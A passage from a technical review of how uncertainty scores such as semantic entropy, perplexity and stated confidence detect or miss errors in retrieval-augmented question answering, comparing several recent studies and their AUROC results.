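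An operator can detect empty retrieval by recording whether the search returned anything, so it matters which form is more common. In the ordinary graph runs, Julka found 141 silent errors. Search records existed for 89 of them, and all 89 searches had returned passages. Even if the other 52 searches all returned nothing, 63% of the silent errors would still have followed a search that returned passages.

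That does not show that wrong passages caused the errors. The model may have misread good passages, ignored them in favour of false information it had learned strongly in training, or given a defensible answer to an ambiguous question, so Julka treats the silent-error rate as an upper bound on lock-in. Julka also notes that 134 of the 141 errors triggered a warning from a check on the passages or the graph, and takes this as evidence of a retrieval fault. But the graph check often flagged correct answers too. On 2Wiki, it put 144 of the 182 answers it could score in its highest-risk band, and 72% of those 144 were correct.

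### The stress test

Julka switched off the fallback to dense search, along with several other aids such as splitting a question into steps, to test what happens when retrieval cannot recover. On the clinical set, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 67.0%, and the AUROC of the main disagreement score fell from 0.81 to 0.233. Wrong answers therefore tended to be more consistent than correct ones, so an operator who accepted the most consistent answers first would have favored errors.

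The overall AUROC of 0.233 combines two groups of questions. Of the 66 errors, 48 were silent, and in all 48 the search had found nothing usable and the model had answered unanimously from memory. Where the search did find passages, the AUROC was much higher, at 0.79. If the 48 silent errors ranked below nearly every right answer in uncertainty and the other 18 had an AUROC of about 0.79, the overall AUROC would be 18/66 × 0.79, or about 0.22, which is close to 0.233.

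The score's AUROC probably fell so far below 0.5 because the score also rises when wording differs. Right answers drawn from passages would vary a little in phrasing, so they would get higher uncertainty scores than wrong answers that were identical across samples. Count-based semantic entropy ignores phrasing, and its AUROC fell only to 0.46, close to guessing.

The clinical result therefore mostly concerns empty retrieval, which is the easier kind of retrieval failure to catch. A dense retriever that always returns the nearest passages will rarely come back empty in this sense, so its silent errors need another explanation. The 2Wiki stress test is more troubling. Of its 130 silent errors, 110 came from empty retrieval, but the other 20 occurred when the system retrieved passages about the wrong thing. Even among the questions with passages, the AUROC was only 0.65. All 58 of the four-step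 questions that the system answered were wrong, with almost no variation between samples.

Julka also tried to break the agreement by choosing passages more randomly. In a 100-question version of the clinical stress test, the average overlap fell from 0.67 to 0.29, but the number of silent errors stayed at 24. All 24 occurred when retrieval returned nothing, so there were no passages to vary. The experiment therefore leaves open the mixture argument's central prediction, that different passages would break the agreement on errors like the Osireion answer.

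The remaining evidence for that prediction is correlational. In all six sets, the graph system's passages varied more between samples than the dense system's, and a smaller share of its errors was silent, though the two systems also used different prompts. Across 74 wrongly answered questions in a separate run on the shared HotpotQA collection, answers tended to vary less when the passages were more similar between samples (rank correlation −0.24). Julka predicts a correlation in this direction, but one this weak leaves most of the variation unexplained.

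### Asking for a confidence instead of more answers

Julka also asked GPT-4o-mini once for its confidence in each saved answer. Two unanimous answers can receive different confidence scores, so these scores can in principle separate silent errors from silent successes.

| Run | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical set, stress test | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Clinical set, ordinary | 0.65 | 0.81 |
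| HotpotQA, ordinary | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| HotpotQA, shared collection, ordinary | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 2Wiki, stress test | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 2Wiki, ordinary | 0.49 | 0.69 |

A single question that took little compute caught most of the errors that sampling missed on the clinical set. It was nearly useless on 2Wiki, where many wrong answers name a plausible relative or colleague of the right person. Neither method was consistently better, and an operator would have needed labelled errors from the same kind of question to know in advance which to use.

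### Silent errors without retrieval

Models also repeat wrong answers when no retriever is involved. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. They call an error self-consistent when 15 random samples and the model's most likely answer all have the same wrong meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

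Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent ones. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, since the researchers selected errors with no disagreement and semantic entropy measures disagreement. Other scores also did badly, which is more informative. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63 and P(True) had one of 0.53 to 0.75, so these errors were often confident as well as consistent.

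Estimates of how often a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples vary widely. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, report that about 12% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's wrong answers on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, were identical in all ten samples. They then trained the model on varied phrasings of correct answers, which made its wrong answers differ more and raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.705 to as much as 0.759. Only organisations that can train the model they use can apply this remedy.

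*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found agreement much less reliable in an analysis of 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected for a graduate course. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of its 50 samples agreed. Part of that agreement came from a preference for certain answer positions, which short factual questions do not have.

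Those models mostly answered without extended reasoning, which is now standard in leading models. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated its effect by turning the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off. With n wrong answers to a problem, of which n_a give the particular answer a, the chance that two of them coincide is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

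Reasoning raised the average of C in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.13. For the larger model on one mathematics set, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also lowered the share of problems on which most samples were wrong, from 37% to 14% when averaged over the ten comparisons. A reasoning model may therefore make fewer silent errors in total, even though its wrong answers are more likely to repeat.

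Results from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) suggest that even strong models do not repeat every error. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes frontier models' errors as deterministic because the few that occurred on a 77-question official test appeared in all five samples. But on a set of 1,037 questions, a majority vote over five samples corrected 18 of the about 28 errors in GPT-5's first answers, which means that most of those errors did produce disagreement among the samples.

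This work complicates Julka's explanation, because if models repeat wrong answers even without retrieval, some of the silent errors in a RAG system would have occurred whatever the retriever returned. Julka compared three retrieval set-ups but did not test the same questions without passages, so the study cannot show how many silent errors retrieval added.

Two other papers better isolate the effect of misleading passages. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) used only questions that the models could already answer correctly, so any new error had to come from the passages. Misleading passages led the models to answer incorrectly and express more confidence, even when only part of the retrieved text was false.

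*LODESTAR* (2026) tested whether entropy could identify bad passages. For each question, a model answered from each of ten candidate passages, and the researchers chose the passage whose answer had the lowest token entropy. The chosen passage was misleading 30.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for random choice, so entropy did not help in that test. This result is hard to reconcile with the strong link between entropy and hallucination in *Beyond the Context Window*, unless that study's deliberately chosen passages explain the difference.

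### Changing the evidence or the model

If samples agree because they share the same passages, one response is to change the passages. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) treats the retriever and the model as separate sources of uncertainty. Its method perturbs the search and reasoning, then measures how consistent the resulting answers are. Julka suggests a narrower version, in which the system hides the entity that dominates the search and answers again. For example, if hiding Ramesses II changed the answer to "Seti I", the first answer would have depended on Ramesses II. Julka has not tested this method, and it would fail if the collection contained no passage with the right answer, because every search would then return defective evidence.

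Using a second model is another option. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors were also consistent errors of a larger model from another developer. They therefore trained a small classifier on a second model's internal states as it read the first model's answer. Combining this with a similar classifier for the first model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when training and test questions came from the same set. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 GPQA questions, and two of those were grading mistakes.

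The models in those tests did not share retrieved passages, and a second model is a much weaker check if it reads the same passages as the first. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of attacks on RAG systems, models from three vendors all read passages that an attacker had filled with false information. Their agreement was 0.96, where 1 is complete, and they were wrong 99% of the time. Deliberate poisoning is more extreme than an ordinary failed search, but the mixture argument applies to both.

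## The case that added text distorts the score

Retrieved text can also distort the uncertainty scores of answers that do vary between samples. It can change how widely the model spreads probability without changing how likely the answer is to be true. Soudani and colleagues found that scores usually fall when a system adds passages, even irrelevant ones, so wrong answers can receive low uncertainty scores. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) argue that copying a good answer from a passage also triggers a process that raises entropy, which can make the answer seem unreliable.

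### Five conditions for a sound score

Soudani and colleagues compare the score of a model's answer from memory with the score of its answer to the same question after the system adds a passage. In their example, the model has to name Manchester United's stadium, Old Trafford.

| Answer from memory | Answer with the passage | What the passage says | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | The stadium is Old Trafford | Fall |
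| Wembley | Wembley | The stadium is Old Trafford | Rise |
| Wembley | Old Trafford | The stadium is Old Trafford | Fall |
| Old Trafford | Wembley | The stadium is Old Trafford | Rise |
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Nothing about the stadium | Stay about the same |

The conditions assume that the passage is true and does not contradict itself. The two conditions about changed answers follow from the premise that a false answer should always have a higher uncertainty score than a true one. The other three rest on intuition. *LLM Microscope* (2025) independently proposes something close to the last condition, that irrelevant text should raise a model's confidence little or not at all.

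This scheme does not handle partial retrieval well. The passage naming Edith Valler as the library's architect neither supports nor contradicts "Ostrey", so the scheme treats it as irrelevant to the answer and implies that the score should not change. But the name might help the model recall the right town, which would justify lower uncertainty.

A score can also break these conditions and still rank answers well. If adding passages halved every score, the AUROC among answers with passages would not change, even though wrong answers would break the second and fourth conditions. But an operator who had chosen a cut-off of 0.3 using answers without retrieval would accept a wrong answer whose score fell from 0.4 to 0.2.

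### What irrelevant text did to the scores

Soudani and colleagues tested Llama 2 chat and Mistral, both with 7 billion parameters, on about 3,000 questions from each of three sets: NQ-open (real Google queries), TriviaQA, and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. They sampled ten answers per question and compared the model's most likely answer with the reference answer. They gave the models passages from three retrievers, including the vector-based Contriever, and in separate conditions supplied the correct passage or a random one.

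The table gives the average degree score, which measures how much the ten answers differ.

| Model and question set | No passage | Random passage | Contriever | Correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, PopQA | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2, PopQA | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Mistral, NQ-open | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2, NQ-open | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
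| Llama 2, TriviaQA | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

On PopQA, a random passage made Mistral's answers agree about as closely as did a passage that Contriever selected for the question. An operator looking only at the degree score could not have told useful evidence from useless. The effect was much smaller on TriviaQA, where random passages raised Llama 2's predictive entropy, a score based on the probabilities of whole answers, from 1.14 to 1.42. The researchers' statement that any added text lowers uncertainty is therefore too broad.

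Differences between the prompts may explain part of the fall. The prompt with a passage included an instruction to answer in at most ten tokens, using the passage or the model's memory, while the prompt without a passage included only an instruction to answer the question. Short answers can vary less, so a fair comparison would have used the same instructions in both cases.

Refusals may explain more of it. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, gave the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model a random document with each TriviaQA question. The model declined to answer 98% of the time, even on questions it could answer correctly without a document. Without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, it declined only 4% of the questions it could answer from memory. If Mistral also declined in most of its samples, its low degree score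 would reflect refusals rather than false confidence.

Another result from Soudani and colleagues fits this explanation. When they looked only at questions where the model gave the same answer with and without a random passage, most scores rose. The large overall falls must therefore come mainly from questions where the answer changed. Some of those answers may have changed to refusals, but the researchers did not separate refusals from other answers, so their data cannot confirm this. The distinction matters in practice because a system can count refusals as a sign of uncertainty, as Farquhar and colleagues did and as *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) does.

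### Right and wrong answers both looked safer

The next table shows how the degree score changed for Llama 2 on PopQA in each of the five cases. The passages came from Contriever, except in the last row.

| Case | Without passages | With passages | Required change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 0.230 | 0.043 | Fall |
| Same wrong answer | 0.228 | 0.073 | Rise |
| Wrong answer became right | 0.588 | 0.035 | Fall |
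| Right answer became wrong | 0.320 | 0.115 | Rise |
| Same answer, random passage | 0.256 | 0.309 | Stay about the same |

The score fell in all four cases with retrieved passages, including the two in which it should have risen. Most other scores did the same, though predictive entropy changed as required on TriviaQA when a right answer became wrong. The fifth condition also failed in most tests on NQ-open and TriviaQA. Every score passed it on PopQA with Mistral, but a pass meant only that the researchers found no statistically significant change. Eccentricity passed even though it rose from 0.059 to 0.362.

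In this test, the researchers sorted cases by whether the answers were right, not by what the passages contained. The "same wrong answer" row therefore includes questions for which Contriever found only related or incomplete text. This makes the row a poor test of contradiction but more useful for studying partial retrieval, because it shows that wrong answers can look less uncertain after retrieval that fails to correct them. A second version of the test used a classifier to detect contradictions and gave similar results.

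The wrong answers still had higher average scores than the right ones, at 0.073 and 0.115 compared with 0.043 and 0.035. The score therefore contained some information about errors, but on a much smaller scale.

Soudani and colleagues also report that AUROC was often lower with retrieval than without, except when the model received the correct passage. They attribute this to the scores' failure to account for the passages. Another possible reason, based on the table, is that retrieval corrected the errors that were easiest to detect. The wrong answers it corrected had an average score of 0.588 beforehand, while those that stayed wrong had an average of 0.228, almost the same as answers that were right both times. Removing the easy errors and leaving those that scored like correct answers would lower AUROC even if the added text had no effect on the score.

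### A correction that uses support from the passages

Soudani and colleagues propose to multiply the score by a factor that depends on how well the passages support the answer. Here r₁ is the answer from memory, r₂ is the answer with passages c, and U is the original score for r₂:

α = k₁ × E(r₁, r₂) + k₂ × R(c, q, r₁) + k₃ × R(c, q, r₂)

U_corrected = (k₄ − α) × U

E and R both range from 0 to 1. E measures how closely the two answers agree in meaning, and R measures how well the passages support an answer to question q. The most successful version used MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims against a text, to compute R, and set the constants k₁ to k₄ to 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20.

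If the model answers "Old Trafford" both times and the passage fully supports it, the factor is 1.20 − 1.00 = 0.20, so the score falls by 80%. If the model keeps answering "Wembley" even though the passage contradicts it, the factor is 1.20 − 0.05 = 1.15, so the score rises by 15%. The correction mostly measures how well the passage supports the final answer, because that support has by far the largest weight.

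For Llama 2, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.675 to 0.759 on NQ-open, from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA. For Mistral, the AUROC rose less, from 0.657 to 0.697 on NQ-open and from 0.685 to 0.701 on PopQA, and it fell from 0.788 to 0.777 on TriviaQA. The researchers did not report how well MiniCheck's support value performs alone, so it is unclear how much the original uncertainty score contributed. They also did not test the correction with irrelevant passages.

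The correction also does little to make uncertainty rise for unchanged wrong answers, the condition that most clearly motivated it. On NQ-open, Llama 2's semantic entropy rose for 34% of these answers before the correction and 33% after it. The AUROC improved because the correction lowered the scores of well-supported answers, not because it raised the scores of unchanged wrong ones.

The corrected score has a further limit when retrieval is partial. With only the passage about the architect, neither "Ostrey" nor "Leeds" has any support. If the model gave the same answer from memory, the factor is 1.15 for both, so the corrected score ranks them as the original did. A silent error with a degree score of 0 also stays at 0 whatever the factor is.

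### How copying can raise entropy

Kuleshova and colleagues studied what happens inside a model when it uses a passage well. Suppose the retriever returns both library passages and the model has begun to write "Edith Valler grew up in". The argument has four steps.

1. An induction head, a component that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current words and copies what came next, focuses on "Ostrey" in the passage. This raises the probability of "Ostrey" and lowers the entropy.
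2. The same activity excites entropy neurons, a small set of units in the network's last layer. They hardly affect which token ranks first, but they increase the overall size of the vector from which the model computes a score for each token.
3. The network divides this vector by a measure of its size before computing the token scores. A larger vector therefore leaves a smaller share for the part that distinguishes "Ostrey" from other tokens, and the scores move closer together.
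4. Closer scores give more even probabilities. "Ostrey" is still the most likely token, but the entropy is higher than it would have been without the entropy neurons.

In an invented example, two candidate tokens have scores of 4 and 1. The first has a probability of 95%, and the entropy is 0.19 nats. If the division halves both scores, the first token's probability falls to 82% and the entropy rises to 0.48 nats, although the model would still choose the same token.

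The researchers tested the steps by ablation, replacing the activity of chosen components with its average value to remove their specific contribution. They chose correct answers that showed strong copying on CoQA, the set of questions about a supplied passage. Ablating the five strongest induction heads made the correct answer less likely and raised the entropy, both by more than ablating five random heads did. Ablating these heads also reduced the activity of the entropy neurons in all three models tested. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it.

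These results support each step in the argument, but entropy rose when the researchers removed the copying heads, so copying lowers entropy on balance. The entropy neurons offset only part of that reduction. Whether this produces many false alarms depends on how large the offset is compared with the difference in entropy between good and bad answers, which the ablations did not measure.

There is some direct evidence of false alarms. For one group of CoQA answers, Qwen3 8B's entropy predicted a hallucination, but its copying heads were active enough to suggest that the answer came from the text. Only 8.1% of these answers were hallucinated, compared with about 15% of all the model's CoQA answers.

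An independent study raises doubts about how strong the mechanism is. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) gave models statements that contradicted their knowledge, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy", and asked them to complete the same sentence again. Ablating the entropy neurons made the models copy the false statement more often, which suggests that these neurons restrain copying, but even among the kinds of answer it affected most, only 2% to 6% switched to copying. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons also had smaller output weights than other neurons, although the usual explanation is that large weights allow them to increase the size of the vector.

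### The gated entropy score

INTRYGUE multiplies entropy by a number that is low when the induction heads are copying. When such a head finds nothing to copy, most of its attention tends to rest on an uninformative token, such as a punctuation mark. The sink rate measures this as the largest average share of attention that the answer's tokens give to any single position. With s_i as the sink rate of head i and e_t as the entropy at token t, the score is

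INTRYGUE = f(s_1, …, s_k) × g(e_1, …, e_n)

For short answers, f and g are averages. For long answers, f is the lowest sink rate and g is the highest token entropy, so that averaging doesn't hide one doubtful passage in a summary. The model produces both signals while it writes the answer, so the method needs no extra samples. But it is a white-box method because it requires access to the model's internal attention values.

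The researchers compared the method with 15 others on six open models of 4 to 13 billion parameters. Two of the four tasks used questions, and the other two, CNN/DM and XSum, used summaries of news articles. The table shows some of the AUROC results. Errors here are mainly unsupported answers. Plain entropy uses the same average or maximum as the gated score.

| Task and model | Gated score | Plain entropy | Best other method |
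|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO questions, Mistral 7B | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| MS MARCO questions, Llama 2 13B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| CNN/DM summaries, Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| CoQA, Mistral 7B | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| CoQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| CoQA, Qwen3 8B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| XSum summaries, Qwen3 8B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The gated score clearly improved on plain entropy for long answers to MS MARCO questions. On CoQA, whose short answers most resemble those in the other question-answering experiments, gating made almost no difference for these models. Average entropy was already fairly good on CoQA, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that entropy fails when a model answers from text. Many of the differences between the gated score and the best other method are also smaller than the variation between the five runs.

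Gating can add false alarms too. A correct "yes" or "no" often requires reasoning about the passage rather than copying from it, so the sink rate stays high. On correct yes-or-no answers in CoQA, the false-alarm rate rose from 31% with plain entropy to 43% with gating for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 38% to 40% for Mistral.

Passages that are wrong or about the wrong thing are the greater danger for RAG. If the model copies "Carrick" from the passage about the theatre, its induction heads are active and the gate lowers the wrong answer's uncertainty score. Kuleshova and colleagues warn that their method measures faithfulness to the text, so it gives low uncertainty scores when a model repeats false information from that text.

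### Whether the two errors conflict

Soudani and colleagues compared scores for the same question with and without a passage, and found that the added text makes them too low. Kuleshova and colleagues compared the entropy of a copied answer with what it would have been without the entropy neurons, and found that using the text makes scores too high. Both findings can be true because the comparisons are different.

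Suppose an answer from memory has an entropy of 1.0. A correct passage might lower it to 0.4, but without the entropy neurons it would have fallen to 0.2. An irrelevant passage might lower the entropy of a wrong answer to 0.3. The correct answer would then have the higher entropy. No experiment has measured both effects on the same questions, so it is unknown how often they combine to reverse the order.

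Both corrections also lower the score when the answer appears to come from the passages. They differ when retrieval is misleading. A good support checker should detect that a passage about the theatre does not answer a question about the library, but an induction head may still copy "Carrick" from it. If the passage is about the right person but contains a false fact, both corrections lower the wrong answer's score.

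### Newer tests of confidence under noisy context

Soudani and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, and later work supports some of their findings more clearly than others. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, excluded refusals, which removes one of the main doubts about the earlier result. They tested Llama on English questions and Qwen on Chinese ones, mostly using models with about 7 billion parameters. They measured calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy) with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better.

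On the English questions, the Brier score for confidence derived from the entropy of repeated answers worsened from 0.126 without passages to 0.305 with ten passages that did not contain the answer. It improved to 0.030 when one of the ten contained the answer. Unhelpful text therefore made the model overconfident even among answers that were not refusals. On the Chinese questions, the unhelpful passages made almost no difference (0.253 and 0.256), but one supporting passage again improved the score.

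A model that was right 97% of the time and completely confident in every answer would also get a value of 0.030, so the score may still be unable to find the remaining errors. Confidence based on the degree and eigenvalue scores became less well calibrated when the researchers added a supporting passage, so the choice of score matters here as well.

Stated confidence rises with unhelpful text too. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a correct passage and added two others, both of the same kind. Irrelevant passages raised the models' average stated confidence and lowered its AUROC by 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15.7% for a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size. Passages on the right subject that did not answer the question also lowered AUROC, but by less. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same, although the models' accuracy warranted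 lower confidence.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) isolates the effect of context more cleanly by taking a model's unfinished reasoning and asking for the model's confidence with and without additional context around the same problem. On average, confidence was higher with the additional context. Since the reasoning was identical, the difference cannot come from a better or worse solution.

Adding irrelevant text can also raise measured uncertainty, which does not contradict the evidence that such text makes models overconfident. In a newer paper, *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) added ten random documents to ten retrieved ones. Uncertainty rose and accuracy fell on two of three tasks for most of the RAG methods they tested. They used multiple-choice questions, which prevent refusals, and measured uncertainty by how many options the system must keep to include the right one at a chosen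 rate, such as 90%. The threshold for keeping an option is set using questions with known answers. If the added documents make the model less accurate, the threshold loosens and the system keeps more options, even if the model's own confidence has not fallen.

Liu and colleagues propose three rules for how confidence should respond to noise. A model should ignore irrelevant passages, rely on its own knowledge if no passage helps, and also rely on its own knowledge if the passages conflict. The last rule differs from the second condition of Soudani and colleagues, under which a contradicting passage should raise uncertainty, because Soudani and colleagues take the passage to be true, while Liu and colleagues assume that the model cannot tell which passage to trust. For a company whose contracts or manuals were never in the training data, raising the uncertainty when passages conflict would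 be safer than having the model rely on its own knowledge.

Training on about 2,000 examples that followed these rules helped considerably. Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. With passages from Contriever, training reduced this error from 0.472 to 0.193 for Llama 3.1 8B and raised the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.616 to 0.812. For the DeepSeek model of the same size, training improved calibration but left the AUROC at about 0.68.

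All of these tests of entropy, disagreement or the effect of noisy passages used open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Yeh and Li found that random text can still drastically change the behaviour of larger models, with up to 80 billion parameters, but they did not test whether uncertainty scores detect errors. They did find that relevant documents made the models assign higher probability to their answers. On TriviaQA questions that Gemma 3 could not answer from memory, a relevant document cut refusals to 7%, while 28% of its answers were wrong. Yeh and Li counted a document as relevant even if it held only part of the information, so some of those errors may have come from partial evidence that led the model to answer without giving it enough information.

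## The view that the score works only when the passages constrain the answer

Ansari and Agrahari hold that low perplexity is informative in some retrieval states and misleading in others. When the evidence is missing, low perplexity may show only that the model remembers something. Their experiments count an answer as an error if the retrieved passages don't support it, even if the answer is true.

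### How a passage makes an invented detail improbable

Perplexity depends on how probable the model finds the answer given the question and the passages. When both library passages are in the prompt, the model can copy "Ostrey" from the text, and "Leeds" becomes improbable. When the prompt contains only the passage naming the architect, nothing in the text favours any town, so the model relies on its parametric memory. If training left a strong association between Edith Valler and Leeds, the model gives "Leeds" a high probability.

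The table gives invented figures for a ten-token answer in which nine tokens have a probability of 0.9 and only the town's probability changes.

| Passages in the prompt | Town in the answer | Probability of the town | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Ostrey (supported) | 0.95 | 1.11 |
| Both | Leeds (unsupported) | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| Architect only | Leeds, from a strong memory (unsupported) | 0.90 | 1.11 |
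| Architect only | Leeds, as a guess (unsupported) | 0.40 | 1.20 |

A cut-off of 1.15 would catch the invented town when both passages are present but accept the one that comes from a strong memory. It would also catch the guess, even though the evidence is missing. The score therefore fails when the passages lack the fact and the model also has a strong memory. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* starts from the opposite expectation, that a model will probably be uncertain if none of its passages is useful, and both expectations can be right for different questions.

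### The test with planted errors

Ansari and Agrahari first tested the favourable case, using four open models of up to 14 billion parameters on HotpotQA and SQuAD. Each model answered questions from retrieved passages. The researchers then prompted it to make one unsupported change to an answer, such as altering a name, date or number, joining two retrieved facts into a relation the text does not state, or adding a plausible detail. They kept a changed answer only if an AI judge found it unsupported.

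They also matched the two kinds of answer by word count, so that length could not distinguish them. Length alone then had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53, while perplexity reached 0.81 to 0.91 across the eight combinations of model and question set. In every combination, perplexity beat the best of three tools that don't use the model's uncertainty, which scored 0.68 to 0.84. With a cut-off strict enough that at least 95% of alarms were right, perplexity typically caught 37% of the planted errors.

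A combined score, which adds the average and lowest token probabilities and the distance between the answer's vector and the passages' vector, had a similar AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. Its main advantage was that it cut the expected calibration error from 0.072 to 0.035.

These results show that perplexity can detect a claim that clashes with the passages, but planting the errors made the task easier. The model wrote each false detail because the prompt asked for a change, and the researchers then measured how probable the answer was without that request. In an ordinary error, the model has already rated the false wording as probable while answering the question. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, warn that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination benchmarks, argue more generally that a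 detector's result depends on the benchmark as well as the detector, because the way a benchmark obtains its errors determines which signals a detector can find.

### The test with fewer passages

The second experiment used errors that the models made without any such request. The researchers gave each model only the top-ranked passage and had an AI judge decide whether that passage supported the answer. They ran this test on five combinations of model and question set, and highlighted two in which the score reversed. They also repeated the test with two, three and four passages. Each figure below is the AUROC of perplexity for 100 answers, with the number of unsupported answers in brackets.

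| Model and question set | 1 passage | 2 passages | 3 passages | 4 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, HotpotQA | 0.285 (71) | 0.754 (30) | 0.790 (32) | 0.825 (26) |
| Qwen2.5 14B, SQuAD | 0.200 (93) | 0.757 (43) | 0.759 (43) | 0.827 (48) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | – | 0.634 (42) | 0.663 (34) | 0.620 (33) |

An AUROC of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen unsupported answer will have lower perplexity than a randomly chosen supported one about four times in five. Suppose a system gives five supported (S) and five unsupported (U) answers, which rank U, U, U, S, S, U, S, U, S, S from lowest to highest perplexity. Of the 25 possible pairs of one supported and one unsupported answer, the unsupported answer has the higher perplexity in only 5, so the AUROC is 0.2. An operator who accepts the three answers with the lowest perplexity accepts three unsupported answers, and sending the three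 with the highest perplexity to a reviewer catches only one.

In the Qwen test, nearly every answer was unsupported, so the operator would have accepted mostly unsupported answers under any rule. Using perplexity to choose which answers to review would have made this worse, because the few supported answers would have tended to go to review first.

Reversing the score would help only if the operator already knew that retrieval had failed. With planted errors, Qwen's perplexity had an AUROC of 0.878 on SQuAD, which reversing the score would have lowered to 0.122.

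### Refusals and completions from memory

Ansari and Agrahari inspected the answers and found two recurring patterns. In one, the model declined to answer but repeated names from the question that were not in the passage. For example, given only the passage about the theatre, a model might write that the text has no information on where the architect of the Tarn Street Library grew up. Perplexity is low because stock phrases and words copied from the question are easy to predict. In the other pattern, the passage lacked the decisive fact and the model gave a plausible answer from parametric memory.

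A completion from memory may be false, whereas a refusal is usually what an operator wants when the evidence is missing, so accepting it does no harm. The paper does not report how many of each occurred. Refusals could easily be common, since a larger Gemma 3 model often declined to answer when Yeh and Li gave it a random document.

Refusals would also help explain why the AUROC fell so far below 0.5. In the invented figures above, an answer recalled confidently from memory gets the same score as a supported answer, which would pull the AUROC towards 0.5. The AUROC falls below 0.5 when unsupported answers tend to be more predictable than supported ones, as formulaic refusals often would be. If refusals made up most of the 93 unsupported answers, the worst result would reflect the labelling rule more than dangerous errors.

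Two AI judges agreed on 99.8% of the one-passage labels, so random mistakes are unlikely. But both judges may have applied the same rule to refusals, so their agreement does not show whether a refusal should count as an error.

### How firm the reversal is

With seven supported answers and 93 unsupported ones, an uninformative score would have an AUROC between about 0.28 and 0.72 in 95% of samples. The result of 0.200 falls outside that range, and the Gemma result is even harder to attribute to chance because it is based on 29 supported answers. Some reversal therefore probably occurred in these samples, but its size is much less certain. Relabelling one of the seven supported answers could change the AUROC by more than 0.1, and the researchers' 95% interval runs from 0.069 to 0.398. The researchers also selected these two combinations because the combinations were prone to reversal, so a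 repeat of the experiment would probably give less extreme figures.

The apparent recovery with a second passage is less certain, because the one-passage results come from different samples of answers than the others. On SQuAD, the number of supported answers rose from 7 with one passage to 57 with two. If only the number of passages had changed, the second-ranked passage would have supplied the answer about seven times as often as the first. But each SQuAD question comes from a single passage, which a retriever should rank first more often than second. This suggests that the questions or test conditions also differed.

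Llama did not show a comparable recovery. Its AUROC stayed between 0.62 and 0.66 with two to four passages, although perplexity had reached an AUROC of 0.883 on planted errors with the same model and question set. Either those passages still lacked the needed facts or Llama's natural errors were harder to detect than planted ones.

Ansari and Agrahari also drew five random sets of questions for the one-passage test and found that perplexity did worse on sets with more unsupported answers (rank correlation −0.805). Poor retrieval would produce this pattern, but so would a larger share of refusals. The length matching, which they describe only for the planted errors, may also have affected this result.

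Proponents of this view do not recommend simply retrieving more passages, because extra ones can distract the model. Nguyen and colleagues found support for this concern when they tested HyDE, a method that has a model write a hypothetical document and then searches for similar text, on a set of olympiad problems. As HyDE retrieved more documents, its accuracy fell markedly and its uncertainty rose. The number of passages therefore does not reliably show whether they contain the answer.

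### Human-labelled answers

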